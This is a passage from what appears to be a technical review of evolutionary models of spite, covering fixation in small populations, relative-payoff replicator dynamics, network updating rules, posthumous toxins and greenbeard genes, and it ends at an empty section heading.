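When both players spend x, raising one player's spending changes this difference at the rate 50/x − 1, which is zero at x = 50. Each player then spends 50 for an even chance of winning 100 and earns nothing on average. A player could gain 8.3 by cutting its spending to 25, but its rival would gain twice as much.

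*Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) shows that with n players the stable effort is n/(n − 1) times the Nash effort. Two players would each spend twice the Nash effort, while ten players competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 10 instead of 9. The factor is the same if each player takes part only with some fixed probability. According to Gu and colleagues, Leininger had already shown that rational players would choose the stable effort if the losers had to pay for the winner's prize.

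Players can even spend more in total than the prize is worth. If their chances of winning depend on effort raised to the power 1.5, two players competing for a prize of 100 each spend 75 at the finite-population equilibrium and lose 25 on average. Either could avoid the loss by spending nothing, but its rival would then win the whole prize and earn 25. Gu and colleagues find that when players must pay to enter, they enter at least as often as at the Nash equilibrium. Entry costs and effort together can then exceed the prize even if the exponent is 1 or less.

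### Chance and extinction

The payoff gap shows which type selection favours, but chance can easily decide the outcome in a small population. A simple model of this lets one individual reproduce at a time, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Eventually one type takes over completely, which biologists call fixation. If all payoffs are equal, a single mutant in a population of size M reaches fixation with probability 1/M.

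In the additive game with only spiteful and passive types, h = 2, k = 0.5 and a baseline payoff of 4, selection favours spite in a population of four and opposes it in a population of ten. A single spiteful mutant takes over the smaller population 27.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance alone, and the larger one 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent. Selection is not strong enough to make the outcome certain in either population, and a larger baseline payoff would bring both figures closer to those expected by chance.

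Hamilton's argument about extinction requires a model in which the population can also grow and shrink. Spite could evolve in Smead and Forber's 2013 model of this kind, but the model was deterministic. The 2019 version adds chance. An individual's probability of reproducing in each generation is its average payoff plus 0.1, and its probability of dying is the population size divided by the environment's carrying capacity. As in Fulker and colleagues' network model, each player receives h + k from an encounter before any harm or cost, so selection again favours spite in populations smaller than 1 + h/k.

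Smead and Forber set h at 0.7 and started each simulation with between one and ten individuals of each type. They checked whether one type made up more than 80 per cent of the population after 10,000 generations. With k between 0.01 and 0.05, the outcome depended mainly on the cost and the carrying capacity. Spite was most successful when the carrying capacity was 200 and the cost was low. Passive types usually prevailed at a carrying capacity of 400, and spiteful populations tended to die out at 100 or below.

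At a carrying capacity of 200, births and deaths balance at about 162 individuals if all are passive and at 20 if all are spiteful. With k = 0.01, selection favours spite in populations below 71, so spite cannot invade a passive population but can resist invasion by passive types once it is established. With k = 0.05, the threshold falls to 15, so spite is not stable even in a population of 20. At a carrying capacity of 100, a spiteful population has only about ten members, and a short run of deaths can eliminate it. Smead and Forber conclude that Hamilton was right about the danger of extinction, but only within certain ranges of cost and carrying capacity.

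Spite is also less common in larger populations in models of the ultimatum game. With prejudiced players and strong selection, Patra and colleagues found less spite among 100 individuals than among 10 or 20. They attribute this to the weak stability of spite in the infinite-population limit, which lets mutants displace spiteful residents more easily as the population grows. *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) reports that a larger population weakens both spite and selfishness and strengthens altruism, while fair strategies remain dominant. In the additive game, the disadvantage of altruists also shrinks as the population grows, from c + b/(M − 1) towards c.

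### When larger benefits favour spite

Forber and Smead (2014), in *An Evolutionary Paradox for Prosocial Behavior*, found that prosocial behaviour can become less likely to evolve as its benefits increase. In their game, a prosocial individual gives its partner b at no cost to itself. A spiteful individual pays a to withhold this benefit, leaving the partner with 1:

| | meets prosocial | meets spiteful |
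|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial** | b | 1 |
| **Spiteful** | b − a | 1 − a |

Prosocial individuals earn a payoff that is higher by *a* than spiteful individuals earn against the same type of partner. Yet in a population of *M* individuals, selection favours spite if *b* exceeds *a*(*M* − 1) + 1. With *a* = 0.1, the threshold for *b* is 3.4 in a population of 25 and 10.9 in a population of 100.

This is again the condition M < 1 + h/k, with b − 1 as the harm and a as the cost. Raising the benefit favours spite because the harm is the withholding of that benefit. In the A, N, S game, harm and benefit are separate, so raising b does not help spiteful types against passive ones, but it does hurt altruists because each altruist gives b to everyone except itself.

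Forber and Smead identify a second effect, which depends on chance. The cost of spite stays at 0.1 as b rises, so it becomes a smaller part of everyone's payoff. If half of a population of 100 is prosocial and individuals can also meet themselves, which removes the negative assortment, spite reduces an individual's payoff by 6.7 per cent at b = 2 but by only 0.7 per cent at b = 26, where selection is too weak to determine the outcome reliably. In simulations without the negative assortment, spite evolved less often, but its success rate still rose with b towards one half, the rate that chance alone would produce if the two types were equally common at the start. By chance alone, a single spiteful mutant among 100 individuals would take over only about once in 100 attempts.

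*Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* tests whether synergy can protect prosocial behaviour. In its first model, two spiteful individuals who meet each lose an extra amount e, for example because they fight. Selection then favours spite if

b > a(M − 1) + 1 + e(M_S − 1).

The last term is zero for a lone spiteful mutant, so the extra cost does not help prevent invasion, but it limits how far spite can spread. With M = 100, a = 0.1, e = 1 and b = 26, selection favours spite until the population contains about 16 spiteful individuals, and the two types then coexist.

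In the second model, two prosocial individuals who meet each gain an extra d, which replaces the last term with d(M_P − 1), where M_P is the number of prosocial individuals. With d = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, a lone spiteful mutant among 99 prosocial individuals would need b to exceed 108.9 to have the advantage. Spite has the advantage only when there are 16 or fewer prosocial individuals. The extra benefit of mutual help therefore protects a prosocial majority, whereas an extra cost of mutual spite leads to a mixture of the two strategies.

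Neither kind of synergy removes the effect of chance. If e and d stay fixed while b becomes very large, they too become a negligible part of the payoffs, and *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox* notes that spite may still evolve in roughly half of all populations. Selection would not weaken in this way if the extra benefit of mutual help grew in proportion to b.

### Is indiscriminate harm selfish?

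In the models above, a spiteful act lowers the actor's own payoff. Patel and colleagues argue that such harm is still selfish if the actor does not choose its victims by genetic similarity. The models' payoffs count offspring before they compete for places in the next generation, whereas Patel and colleagues count only the offspring that survive this competition. Harming others leaves fewer competitors for the actor's own offspring.

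For example, in the additive game with a baseline payoff of 4, each member of a population of four passive individuals leaves one surviving offspring on average. If one of them turns spiteful, its payoff falls to 3.5 and the others' payoffs fall to 3.33. The total is then 13.5, so the spiteful individual can expect 4 × 3.5/13.5 = 1.04 of the four places in the next generation. The act is selfish because it increases the individual's expected number of surviving offspring. In a population of ten, the same calculation gives 0.93, so the act would be spiteful, but selection would oppose it.

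Patel and colleagues test whether harmful behaviour can spread using a version of Hamilton's rule that compares the actor's similarity to its victims with its similarity to the bystanders who benefit from weaker competition. The actor must not be counted as a bystander. Victims chosen at random are as similar to the actor as the bystanders are, so indiscriminate harm spreads only if the actor itself gains. Hamilton's value of −1/(M − 1) comes from counting the actor among the bystanders, so part of the supposed benefit to others is the actor's own gain. Patel and colleagues think this misled several later modellers, including Smead and Forber.

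Patel and colleagues' main example is the "super-territory", a territory larger than its owner needs. Knowlton and Parker had proposed in 1979 that animals might hold such territories out of spite, to exclude others. In Knowlton and Parker's model, an owner's fecundity falls in proportion to the size of its territory. Patel and colleagues confirm the model's equilibrium, at which each owner in a population of M gives up 1/M of its maximum fecundity, or 10 per cent in a population of ten. But as the population approaches this equilibrium, owners of slightly larger territories always have more surviving offspring, so their behaviour is selfish rather than spiteful. The result is the same if offspring stay close to home, because competition between relatives again cancels the effect of relatedness.

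In 2013, Krupp proposed a different classification in *How to distinguish altruism from spite (and why we should bother)*. In a population of constant size, every act that helps some individuals must harm others, so adding up all its effects would erase the difference between helping and harming. Krupp therefore classifies an act by its primary effects, those on the actor and its immediate recipients before competition redistributes the gains and losses. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* makes iron-collecting molecules that benefit its neighbours and toxins that kill them. If making each one lowers the bacterium's own fitness, making the first is altruistic and making the second is spiteful. Krupp argues that natural selection shapes an adaptation mainly through these direct interactions, while the later effects of competition are spread thinly over many individuals.

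Krupp considers the departure from Hamilton's definitions minor, because primary and total effects normally have the same sign. In very small populations, however, they can have opposite signs. In the population of four, the primary effect on the spiteful individual is −0.5, but the total effect on its number of surviving offspring is +0.04. This individual is a quarter of the population, so it receives a substantial share of the competitive benefit.

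The label affects what a biologist should look for, but not the prediction of when harmful behaviour will spread. Under Patel and colleagues' definition, spite requires the actor to direct harm at less related individuals, while selfish harm requires only that the actor or its offspring benefit from weaker competition. Male fig wasps, for example, fight much more intensely when there are fewer males in the fig. Patel and colleagues would call this extreme selfishness if the males attack relatives and non-relatives alike. It could be spite if the males spared their relatives and fighting also left them with fewer surviving offspring. Krupp's definition makes it easier to see that an animal's weapons are adapted for harming others, but it groups together behaviours that spread for different reasons.

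### Spite among predators

In Smead and Forber's model, spite shrinks the population, which in turn favors spite. Spite can affect population size differently when the food supply responds to how much the population eats. Vickery and Brown (2009), in *Spite, egotism, population stability, and resource conservation*, combine a game between predators with a model of their prey. The prey multiply more slowly as they become crowded, each predator's intake levels off when prey are abundant, and the predators multiply according to how much they eat. Spiteful predators harm other predators at some risk to themselves, but they do not destroy prey.

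If spite can invade, conflict among the predators reduces the amount of prey they eat. This can make both populations more stable, whereas altruism can make them less stable. Spite may even increase the number of predators at equilibrium if they had been overhunting, because a larger stock of prey can then produce more food.

Vickery and Brown find that these changes can produce an evolutionarily stable mixture of spiteful and non-spiteful predators. The additive game suggests one way this could happen. If the number of predators rises as spite spreads, the relative advantage of harming others, h/(M − 1), falls, and it may drop to the cost k before all the predators are spiteful.

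## Selection on relative payoff and among neighbours

Spite can spread in a very small population because each victim is a large part of the competition. It can also spread in an infinite population if individuals compete mainly with the opponents they have just faced.

### Replacing the opponent

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, let individuals meet in random pairs and compare scores. The one with the lower score switches to the other's type with a probability proportional to the difference. If sᵢⱼ is the score of type i when it meets type j, the shares change at the rate

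dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ (sᵢⱼ − sⱼᵢ).

If the score is a type's average payoff fᵢ against the whole population, the sum equals fᵢ − φ and this is the ordinary replicator equation. If the score is the payoff aᵢⱼ from that one encounter, an individual can get ahead by lowering its opponent's payoff. Morgan and Steiglitz combine the two, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the single encounter:

sᵢⱼ = (1 − α)fᵢ + αaᵢⱼ.

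Substituting this score gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [Σⱼ (aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ)xⱼ − (1 − α)φ].

The term (1 − α)φ is the population average of the sum before it. The result is therefore the replicator equation with every payoff aᵢⱼ replaced by aᵢⱼ − αaⱼᵢ, and all the earlier stability tests apply to the new matrix.

This result depends on each individual comparing itself with its own opponent. If it compared its latest payoff with that of someone who had played a different opponent, the differences would average out to fᵢ − fⱼ, and the ordinary equation would apply again.

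In the additive game, after dropping the terms common to each column, the new matrix gives altruists a score of −c − αb, passive types 0 and spiteful types −k + αh. Scaled relatedness ρ is therefore −α. Spiteful types win if α exceeds k/h, which is 0.25 for h = 2 and k = 0.5, and altruists cannot win at any α. At α = 0.5, everyone ends up spiteful. A rare passive type would earn more than the residents, but it could not spread because it loses 2 in each encounter while its opponent loses only 0.5.

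*How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* describes a related result by Hilbe, who in 2011 studied an infinite population that interacts and reproduces in random groups of M individuals. Each payoff aᵢⱼ then becomes aᵢⱼ − (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ)/M. This gives the same dynamics as Morgan and Steiglitz's matrix with α = 1/(M − 1), except for their speed. Groups of two give α = 1, and groups of five give α = 0.25, so spite breaks even in groups of five, as it does in a single population of five.

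In the same work, populations with different values of α also compete. Selection favours α = 0 in a game with payoff rows (2, 0) and (3, 1), and α = 1 in a game with rows (3, −3) and (4, −2). However, this difference comes from where zero lies on the payoff scale. The second strategy takes over in both games, after which everyone's adjusted payoff is 1 − α in the first and −2(1 − α) in the second. Adding 3 to every payoff in the second game would make selection favour α = 0 there too, without changing who outscores whom.

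### More Hawks than the payoffs justify

Morgan and Steiglitz apply their equation to a Hawk-Dove game over a resource worth V = 0.4, with a fighting cost of C = 0.6:

| | meets a Hawk | meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −0.1 | V = 0.4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 0.2 |

The stable share of Hawks is

(V/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α)

as long as α is below (C − V)/(C + V), which is 0.2 here. At or above that value, Hawks replace all the Doves. In simulations with 1,000 individuals, the population settled at the predicted numbers from every starting point. The last column below gives the average payoff at each of these mixtures.

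| α | Hawks out of 1,000 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

At α = 0.1, a Hawk earns about 0.044 less per encounter than it would as a Dove and lowers its opponent's payoff by 0.44. The harm is ten times its own loss, the ratio at which spite breaks even at this α. The population took longest to settle at α = 0.2. Exactly at the threshold, the number of Doves falls as 1/t instead of exponentially, because the last few Doves are at almost no disadvantage.

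Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in nature, since an animal's reproductive success usually depends on more than its record against individual opponents. In the additive game with α = 0.05, the harm would have to exceed 20 times the actor's own loss. They suggest looking for indiscriminate spite where the results of one-on-one contests largely decide who survives.

### Does the standard equation exclude spite?

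According to Morgan and Steiglitz, the standard replicator equation rules out spite because its evolutionarily stable strategies are payoff-maximising equilibria. This is true of stable rest points when individuals meet at random and a passive alternative is available. Anyone who lowered their own payoff overall by harming others could then do better by stopping, so the passive type would spread.

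Without a passive type, however, the standard equation can favour spite, as in the additive game when helping lowers the actor's own payoff more than harming does. A willingness to harm can also persist if nobody triggers it. In Forber and Smead's ultimatum game, for example, some fair players would reject unfair offers, but nobody makes them.

The exclusion therefore comes from the assumptions about payoffs and who meets whom, not from the replicator equation itself. Morgan and Steiglitz's model is also a replicator equation, but with different payoffs.

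### When only contests between types count

Veller and Rajpaul (2012), in *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games*, study a population in which payoffs matter only in contests between different types. In each generation, an infinite population pairs up at random, and each pair leaves two offspring of the same type. If the parents are of types i and j, the offspring are of type i with probability

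aᵢⱼ/(aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ),

so all payoffs have to be positive. What a type earns against itself has no effect, because two parents of the same type always have offspring of that type.

If one type outscores both of the others in direct contests, it takes over. It can do so even if another strategy would earn more against every opponent, as in Veller and Rajpaul's example:

| | meets 1 | meets 2 | meets 3 |
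|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy 1** | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| **Strategy 2** | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| **Strategy 3** | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Strategy 2 has the highest payoff in every column, so the ordinary replicator equation leads to a population of strategy 2 in which everyone earns 8. But strategy 1 earns more than its opponent when it meets either of the others, 6 to 4 against strategy 2 and 7 to 3 against strategy 3, so under purely competitive selection strategy 1 takes over and everyone earns 2.

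The A, N, S game also has such a winner if a spiteful act harms its target more than it costs the actor. With a baseline payoff of 4 and the usual numbers, a spiteful type earns 3.5 to a passive type's 2, and 6.5 to an altruist's 1. Its offspring replace the pair 64 per cent of the time in the first case and 87 per cent in the second.

If each type beats one of the others and loses to the third, Veller and Rajpaul find that the population spirals outward until it swings between states with almost only one type. This instability comes from the separate generations. Their update rule changes each share by

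xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ (pᵢⱼ − pⱼᵢ),

where pᵢⱼ is type i's probability of winning against j. In continuous time, the same expression would produce closed orbits, because every gain for one type is an equal loss for another. With separate generations, the population overshoots a little at each step.

Suppose type 1 beats type 2 in 70 per cent of contests, type 2 beats type 3 in 60 per cent, and type 3 beats type 1 in 60 per cent. The rest point has 25 per cent each of types 1 and 2 and 50 per cent of type 3. A population near the rest point circles it about once every 45 generations, and its distance from that point grows by just over half with each circuit. Veller and Rajpaul find that mutation stops this growth once more than about 0.57 per cent of offspring change type at random. The mixture is then stable and attracts every population. Below that rate, the population settles into a repeating cycle in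 which all three types remain present.

Tournaments that reward rank also reward lowering an opponent's score. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* proposes ranking each entrant only against people they have not played.

### Do people pay to get ahead?

Watson and colleagues ran an online experiment in which 346 people first earned points in a five-round game with a computer player. Each could then spend up to ten points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by three points per point spent. The partner could not respond and, unknown to the participants, was fictitious. Points were worth real money, but the whole experiment paid only $0.65 on average.

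| Choice | Participants | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the partner's score | 230 | 66.5 |
| Left it unchanged | 87 | 25.1 |
| Lowered it | 29 | 8.4 |

Spending one point to take three from the partner improves the spender's relative position by two points, so someone who cared only about beating the partner would have spent all ten points on harm. Only 8.4 per cent of participants did any harm, and some of them may have done so by mistake. Of the 16 people who lowered the partner's score and later answered a question about what they had done, only nine reported it correctly.

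Before choosing, most participants read a fictitious report of what earlier players had done. Those who read that others had helped were about 1.25 points more generous, on a scale from −10 to 10, than those who read that others had harmed. Whether the report described the majority or the highest scorer made no clear difference. Most participants still helped after reading about harm, so the reports affected generosity more than they encouraged spite.

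Based on earlier experiments, Watson and colleagues expected a rate of spite between 10 and 40 per cent. They suspect that those experiments overstated it, because many offered a choice only between harming and doing nothing, and in some, harming cost nothing. But their own design may have encouraged kindness, since the first game resembled a test of trust and the instructions called the other person a "partner". They also note that experiments with mock auctions or scarce resources found more spite. Relative position matters in those situations, but few studies have varied the amount of competition while keeping everything else the same.

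### Neighbours on a network

When individuals live at fixed places in a network, they both interact and compete with their neighbours. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, consider a very large network in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, n ≥ 3. They assume weak selection, where the game has a small effect on fitness. The strategies' average shares then follow the replicator equation with aᵢⱼ replaced by aᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ, where bᵢⱼ depends on how individuals replace each other.

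| Updating rule | How it works | bᵢⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| **Birth–death** | An individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | (aᵢᵢ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − aⱼⱼ) / (n − 2) |
| **Death–birth** | A random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the place in proportion to their fitness | [(n + 1)(aᵢᵢ − aⱼⱼ) + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ] / [(n + 1)(n − 2)] |
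| **Imitation** | A random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, in proportion to fitness | [(n + 3)(aᵢᵢ − aⱼⱼ) + 3(aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ)] / [(n + 3)(n − 2)] |

The difference aᵢᵢ − aⱼⱼ appears because offspring stay close to their parents, so each type often meets its own kind. The difference aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ is the relative payoff from Morgan and Steiglitz's equation. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* explains that in local competition, a type benefits both from earning more and from its rival earning less.

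For altruists and passive types in the additive game, the first difference is b − c and the second is −c − b. Birth–death updating weights the two differences equally, so b cancels and only the cost is left. The same happens to h for spiteful types, so ρ = 0 and passive types win, as they do under random meeting. Death–birth updating gives the first difference n + 1 times as much weight as the second. An altruist's advantage over a passive type is then proportional to b − nc, and a spiteful type's is proportional to −h − nk, which corresponds to ρ = 1/n. Altruists win if b/c exceeds n, the number of neighbours, and spiteful types always lose. Under imitation, ρ = 1/(n + 2).

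These values are lower than the assortment r in the network, which is 1/(n − 1). With three neighbours, r is 1/2, so if only the pattern of meetings mattered, helping would spread whenever b exceeded 2c. Instead, b must exceed 3c under death–birth updating and 5c under imitation, while under birth–death updating helping does not spread however large b is. With b = 3 and c = 1, altruists at best break even under death–birth updating.

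The difference between the rules comes from who competes with whom. Under birth–death updating, an individual dies when a neighbour's offspring replaces it. A helper that makes its neighbours more fertile therefore increases the risk of death for itself and its nearby relatives, which exactly cancels the benefit of helping relatives. A harmer reduces this risk but hurts its relatives, and these effects also cancel. Under death–birth updating, deaths are random. The neighbours of an empty place compete to fill it, but they are usually not neighbours of each other, so helping a neighbour does less to strengthen the helper's own rivals.

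The effects do not cancel in non-additive games. The table below applies Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas, with four neighbours, to Morgan and Steiglitz's Hawk-Dove game and to the snowdrift game from the section on well-mixed populations.

| | ρ in the additive game | Hawks | Drivers who shovel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random meeting** | 0 | 67% | 30% |
| **Birth–death** | 0 | 83% | 10% |
| **Imitation** | 1/6 | 45% | 50% |
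| **Death–birth** | 1/4 | 30% | 66% |

Birth–death updating produces more Hawks than random meeting does, much as relative-payoff selection does. A Hawk earns 0.4 more than a Dove it meets, while two Hawks that meet each earn 0.3 less than two Doves do. Birth–death updating weights these differences equally, so the Hawks' advantage over Doves outweighs their losses against each other. Death–birth updating gives those losses five times as much weight as the advantage. Whether living among neighbours makes a population more peaceful therefore depends on the order of births and deaths.

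A network can also change the stability of an equilibrium in a three-strategy game. Ohtsuki and Nowak analyse a cyclic game in which a well-mixed population spirals outward from its interior equilibrium. When each individual has three neighbours, the equilibrium becomes stable under death–birth updating and imitation but stays unstable under birth–death updating.

Their derivation is approximate because it ignores some correlations between individuals two steps apart. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, proves a similar result for infinite grids of three or more dimensions. When selection is weak, the local shares change according to a replicator equation with a modified matrix, combined with diffusion through space. His condition for selection to favour one of two strategies gives the same values of ρ for the additive game, 0 for birth–death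 updating and 1/n for death–birth updating. He also proves that three strategies coexist in many games. He leaves open what happens when the modified equation has two stable outcomes, though he expects one to spread as a wave and displace the other.

### Altruists, egoists and hooligans on a ring

Ohtsuki and Nowak's formulas do not cover strong selection or a ring, where everyone has only two neighbours. Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked (1998) used a model of local interaction to study altruists, egoists and hooligans, who correspond to A, N and S. On a simple ring, such types can persist through imitation.

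Suppose each individual acts towards both neighbours and adds up the two payoffs. It then works out the average payoff of each type among itself and its neighbours, and copies the type with the higher average. All individuals update at the same time.

With b = 5 and c = 1, an altruist at the edge of a large cluster earns 3 and the altruist behind it earns 8. The nearest passive individual earns 5 and the one behind it earns nothing. The edge altruist stays altruistic because it and the altruist behind it average 5.5, more than the 5 its passive neighbour earns. That neighbour switches because it and the passive individual behind it average 2.5, less than the edge altruist's 3. The cluster therefore grows, and the same comparison shows that it grows whenever b is more than 4c.

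With h = 3 and k = 0.5, a single spiteful individual among passive ones earns −1, and each of its neighbours earns −3. Each neighbour sees an average passive payoff of −1.5, which is lower than the spiteful individual's −1, and turns spiteful. The two new spiteful individuals then earn −4 each and the one between them earns −7, while the nearest passive individuals earn −3. The outer two therefore become passive again. The middle one sees only spiteful individuals and does not change, so the original pattern returns.

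Spite can therefore survive on the ring when h is more than 4k, as a pocket that alternates between one and three individuals, but a single pocket never grows larger. Unlike altruists, who help each other when clustered, spiteful individuals in a cluster harm each other.

### Harm that outlives the actor

Individuals can harm more distant victims through the environment. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* models individuals who live in patches and can reduce their own fitness to release a useful resource or a toxin, which spreads and decays over several generations. In the main version, adults die before the substance they release affects anyone, so releasing a resource is posthumous altruism and releasing a toxin is posthumous spite.

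Selection depends on whether the substance ends up where the actor's descendants live. Let p be the probability that a gene descended from the actor is in a given patch after a given number of generations. With D patches of N individuals each, the actor's scaled relatedness to an individual living there at that time is

ρ = (Dp − 1)/(DN − 1).

This is positive where descendants are more likely to be found than if they had spread evenly, and negative elsewhere. Selection favours producing a useful resource if the substance mostly stays with the descendants, and a toxin if it mostly goes elsewhere. Spite therefore tends to evolve when the substance and the offspring travel very different distances. Frequent dispersal and rapid decay also favour spite.

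Spite evolved in simulations on a 13 by 13 grid of patches with 50 individuals per patch, and the level of harm was close to the predicted value. Three in ten offspring left their patch, usually moving only a short way, while the toxin always left and travelled an average distance of eight.

The formula sets demanding conditions. In the actor's home patch after one generation, p is 0.7 and ρ is about 1/72. In a patch that no descendant has reached, ρ is −1/8,449, so the total harm there must exceed 8,449 times the cost to the actor. The model can meet this condition because the toxin affects everyone in a patch, while the cost rises with the fourth power of the amount of toxin released and is therefore almost zero for a small release. Spite would be much harder to establish if the first small release had a substantial cost.

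One objection to calling indiscriminate harm spite does not apply to harm done after the actor's death. Patel and colleagues argue that indiscriminate harm spreads only when the actor itself benefits from weaker competition. A dead actor cannot benefit in this way, because the toxin no longer affects how many of its offspring survive. Only later descendants benefit, so the act lowers the actor's own fitness even after competition is taken into account.

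The distinction between birth–death and death–birth updating also matters less than it does for direct interactions. The effects arrive generations later and can move independently of the actor's offspring, so they do less to increase competition among its close relatives. But when the toxin affects survival instead of fertility and some adults survive into the next generation, an actor may live long enough to be harmed by its own toxin. In that case, spite evolves more readily when few adults survive.

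## Harm and help directed by recognition of type

An individual that can recognise types can choose whom to help or harm, even if it meets partners at random. Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible mark, lets them detect the mark in others and makes them help those who have it. Richard Dawkins later pictured the mark as a green beard, and biologists now call such genes greenbeards. Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, point out that a greenbeard can instead make its carriers harm those who lack the mark.

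### Marked help and marked harm

Suppose a share x of the population carries a mark and everyone else is passive and unmarked. In this section, helping and harming each reduce the actor's payoff by c.

Marked helpers help only each other, and each act gives the recipient b and takes c from the helper. If x is the helpers' share of the population, they earn x(b − c) on average, while passive types earn 0. Their share therefore grows from any starting level if b is larger than c.

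Marked harmers inflict h on every unmarked partner and leave each other alone. They earn −(1 − x)c, while passive types earn −xh, so harm grows only if

x/(1 − x) > c/h.

With c = 1 and h = 2, harmers spread only if they make up more than a third of the population. A rare harmer loses c in almost every encounter, while most passive individuals never meet a harmer. Smead and Forber (2016) state the same threshold as x > c/(h + c) in *The coevolution of recognition and social behavior*.

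Gardner and West derive these conditions from Hamilton's rule. At the gene for the mark, a carrier's relatedness to another carrier is 1. Relatedness averages zero over the whole population, so a carrier's relatedness to a non-carrier must be −x/(1 − x). This is close to zero when carriers are rare, because a non-carrier is then close to the average individual. In the additive game, selection could favour altruism or spite at a given value of ρ, but not both. With a mark, carriers can help positive relatives and harm negative ones, so selection can favour both altruism and spite in the same population.

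Some greenbeards act the same way toward everyone, and the mark determines who is affected. These types lose c in every encounter, which makes it harder for them to spread.

| Greenbeard | Grows if | With b = 3, h = 2, c = 1 | Example from Gardner and West |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helps only carriers** | b > c | any share | Amoebae with a certain adhesion gene stick together and build fruiting bodies without the others |
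| **Helps everyone, but only carriers can benefit** | x > c/b | above 1/3 | Bacteria make a plant produce food that only carriers of their plasmid can use |
| **Harms only non-carriers** | x/(1 − x) > c/h | above 1/3 | Fire ant workers decapitate prospective queens that lack their gene variant |
| **Harms everyone, but carriers are immune** | x > c/h | above 1/2 | Bacteria release toxins to which they are immune |

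### Helpers and harmers with different marks

Now put marked helpers (A), marked harmers (S) and unmarked passive types (N) in one population. Helpers and harmers have different marks, so helpers help only helpers, and harmers harm everyone except harmers. The payoffs are

| | meets A | meets S | meets N |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | b − c = 2 | −h = −2 | 0 |
| **S** | −c = −1 | 0 | −c = −1 |
| **N** | 0 | −h = −2 | 0 |

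Both marked corners, all helpers and all harmers, are stable. Among helpers, residents earn 2, while a rare harmer earns −1 and a rare passive type earns 0. Among harmers, residents earn 0, while a rare helper or passive type earns −2. The passive corner is a borderline case because a lone helper has nobody to help and earns the same as the residents. A few helpers do slightly better, so they spread, slowly at first.

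Without passive types, helpers earn more than harmers if x(b − c) − (1 − x)h > −xc, where x is now the helpers' share. This simplifies to

x > h/(b + h),

which is 0.4 with these numbers. The cost cancels because both types pay it in the same encounters: a helper pays when it meets a helper, and so does a harmer. Raising the harm from 2 to 10 would move the threshold to 0.77.

When all three types are present, a helper earns 2x_A more than a passive type, where x_A is the helpers' share, so the three payoffs are never all equal and there is no interior equilibrium. Populations that start with all three types end with only helpers or only harmers, except those exactly on the boundary between the two basins. Solving the replicator equation for this boundary shows that helpers take over from about 71 per cent of starting populations. If helpers and passive types start with equal shares, harmers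 need about 48 per cent of the population to take over.

In the all-harmer population, everyone carries the mark, so nobody harms anyone and everyone earns 0, compared with −2.5 in the all-spiteful population of the additive game. Gardner and West note that such genes are hard to find because their effects disappear once everyone has them. Biologists could observe the fire ant gene at work only because two copies of it are lethal, which keeps non-carriers in the population.

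### How rare harmers can get started

A harmful greenbeard that is rare overall may still be common locally. Gardner and West consider a population divided into many large groups that exchange few migrants. If M migrants enter each group per generation on average, selection favours a rare type that harms only non-carriers when

h/c > 1 + 2M.

With h = 2 and c = 1, this requires fewer than one migrant every two generations. Harming everyone except immune carriers requires h/c > 2 + 2M, which is impossible with these values. The advantage comes from the mark, because living in groups does not favour indiscriminate help or harm in this model.

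### False beards and poor recognition

A type that has the mark but does not act on it is called a falsebeard. Among marked helpers, it earns b while the residents earn b − c, so it spreads and helping collapses. If harmers had the same mark as helpers, they would also be falsebeards, receiving help without giving any, and would displace helpers from any starting mixture of the two. Gardner and West therefore doubt that greenbeards explain much cooperation among humans, where nothing ties a visible trait firmly to a willingness to help. They expect to find more greenbeards in microbes, where a single gene can produce both the mark and the behaviour.

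Smead and Forber show that help can also fail if recognition evolves. In a population of marked helpers, an individual that often fails to recognise its own type still receives help but gives less, so selection favours poor recognition. Among harmers, an individual that makes this mistake attacks its own type and loses c in fitness, so selection favours accurate recognition.

The paper states that conditional help can invade if recognition is accurate more than c/b of the time, but its payoff tables imply a stricter condition. A rare helper that sometimes mistakes a passive type for its own loses c each time and gets nothing back, so it cannot invade unless recognition is perfect. With b = 3, c = 1 and 90 per cent accuracy, helpers spread only if they already make up more than about 6 per cent of the population.

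Smead and Forber's full model has passive types, conditional helpers, conditional harmers and a combined type that helps its own type and harms others. Each encounter is an opportunity either to help or to harm. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with b and h equal to 1 and the costs of helping (c) and harming (k) both equal to 0.2. Conditional helpers never took over. The combined type did so from a wide range of starting populations, but only when opportunities to harm were more common than opportunities to help. With unequal costs, the combined type keeps its recognition accurate if opportunities to help make up no more than k/(k + c) of encounters.

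*The Evolution of Spite, Recognition, and Morality* (2022) likewise finds that some recognition abilities can evolve together with spite but not with altruism. Smead and Forber suggest that conditional harm may have come first and maintained the recognition that cooperation later needed. But their model does not explain how harmers first passed the threshold, and it assumes that accurate recognition carries no fitness penalty.

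### Toxins, resistance and a three-way cycle

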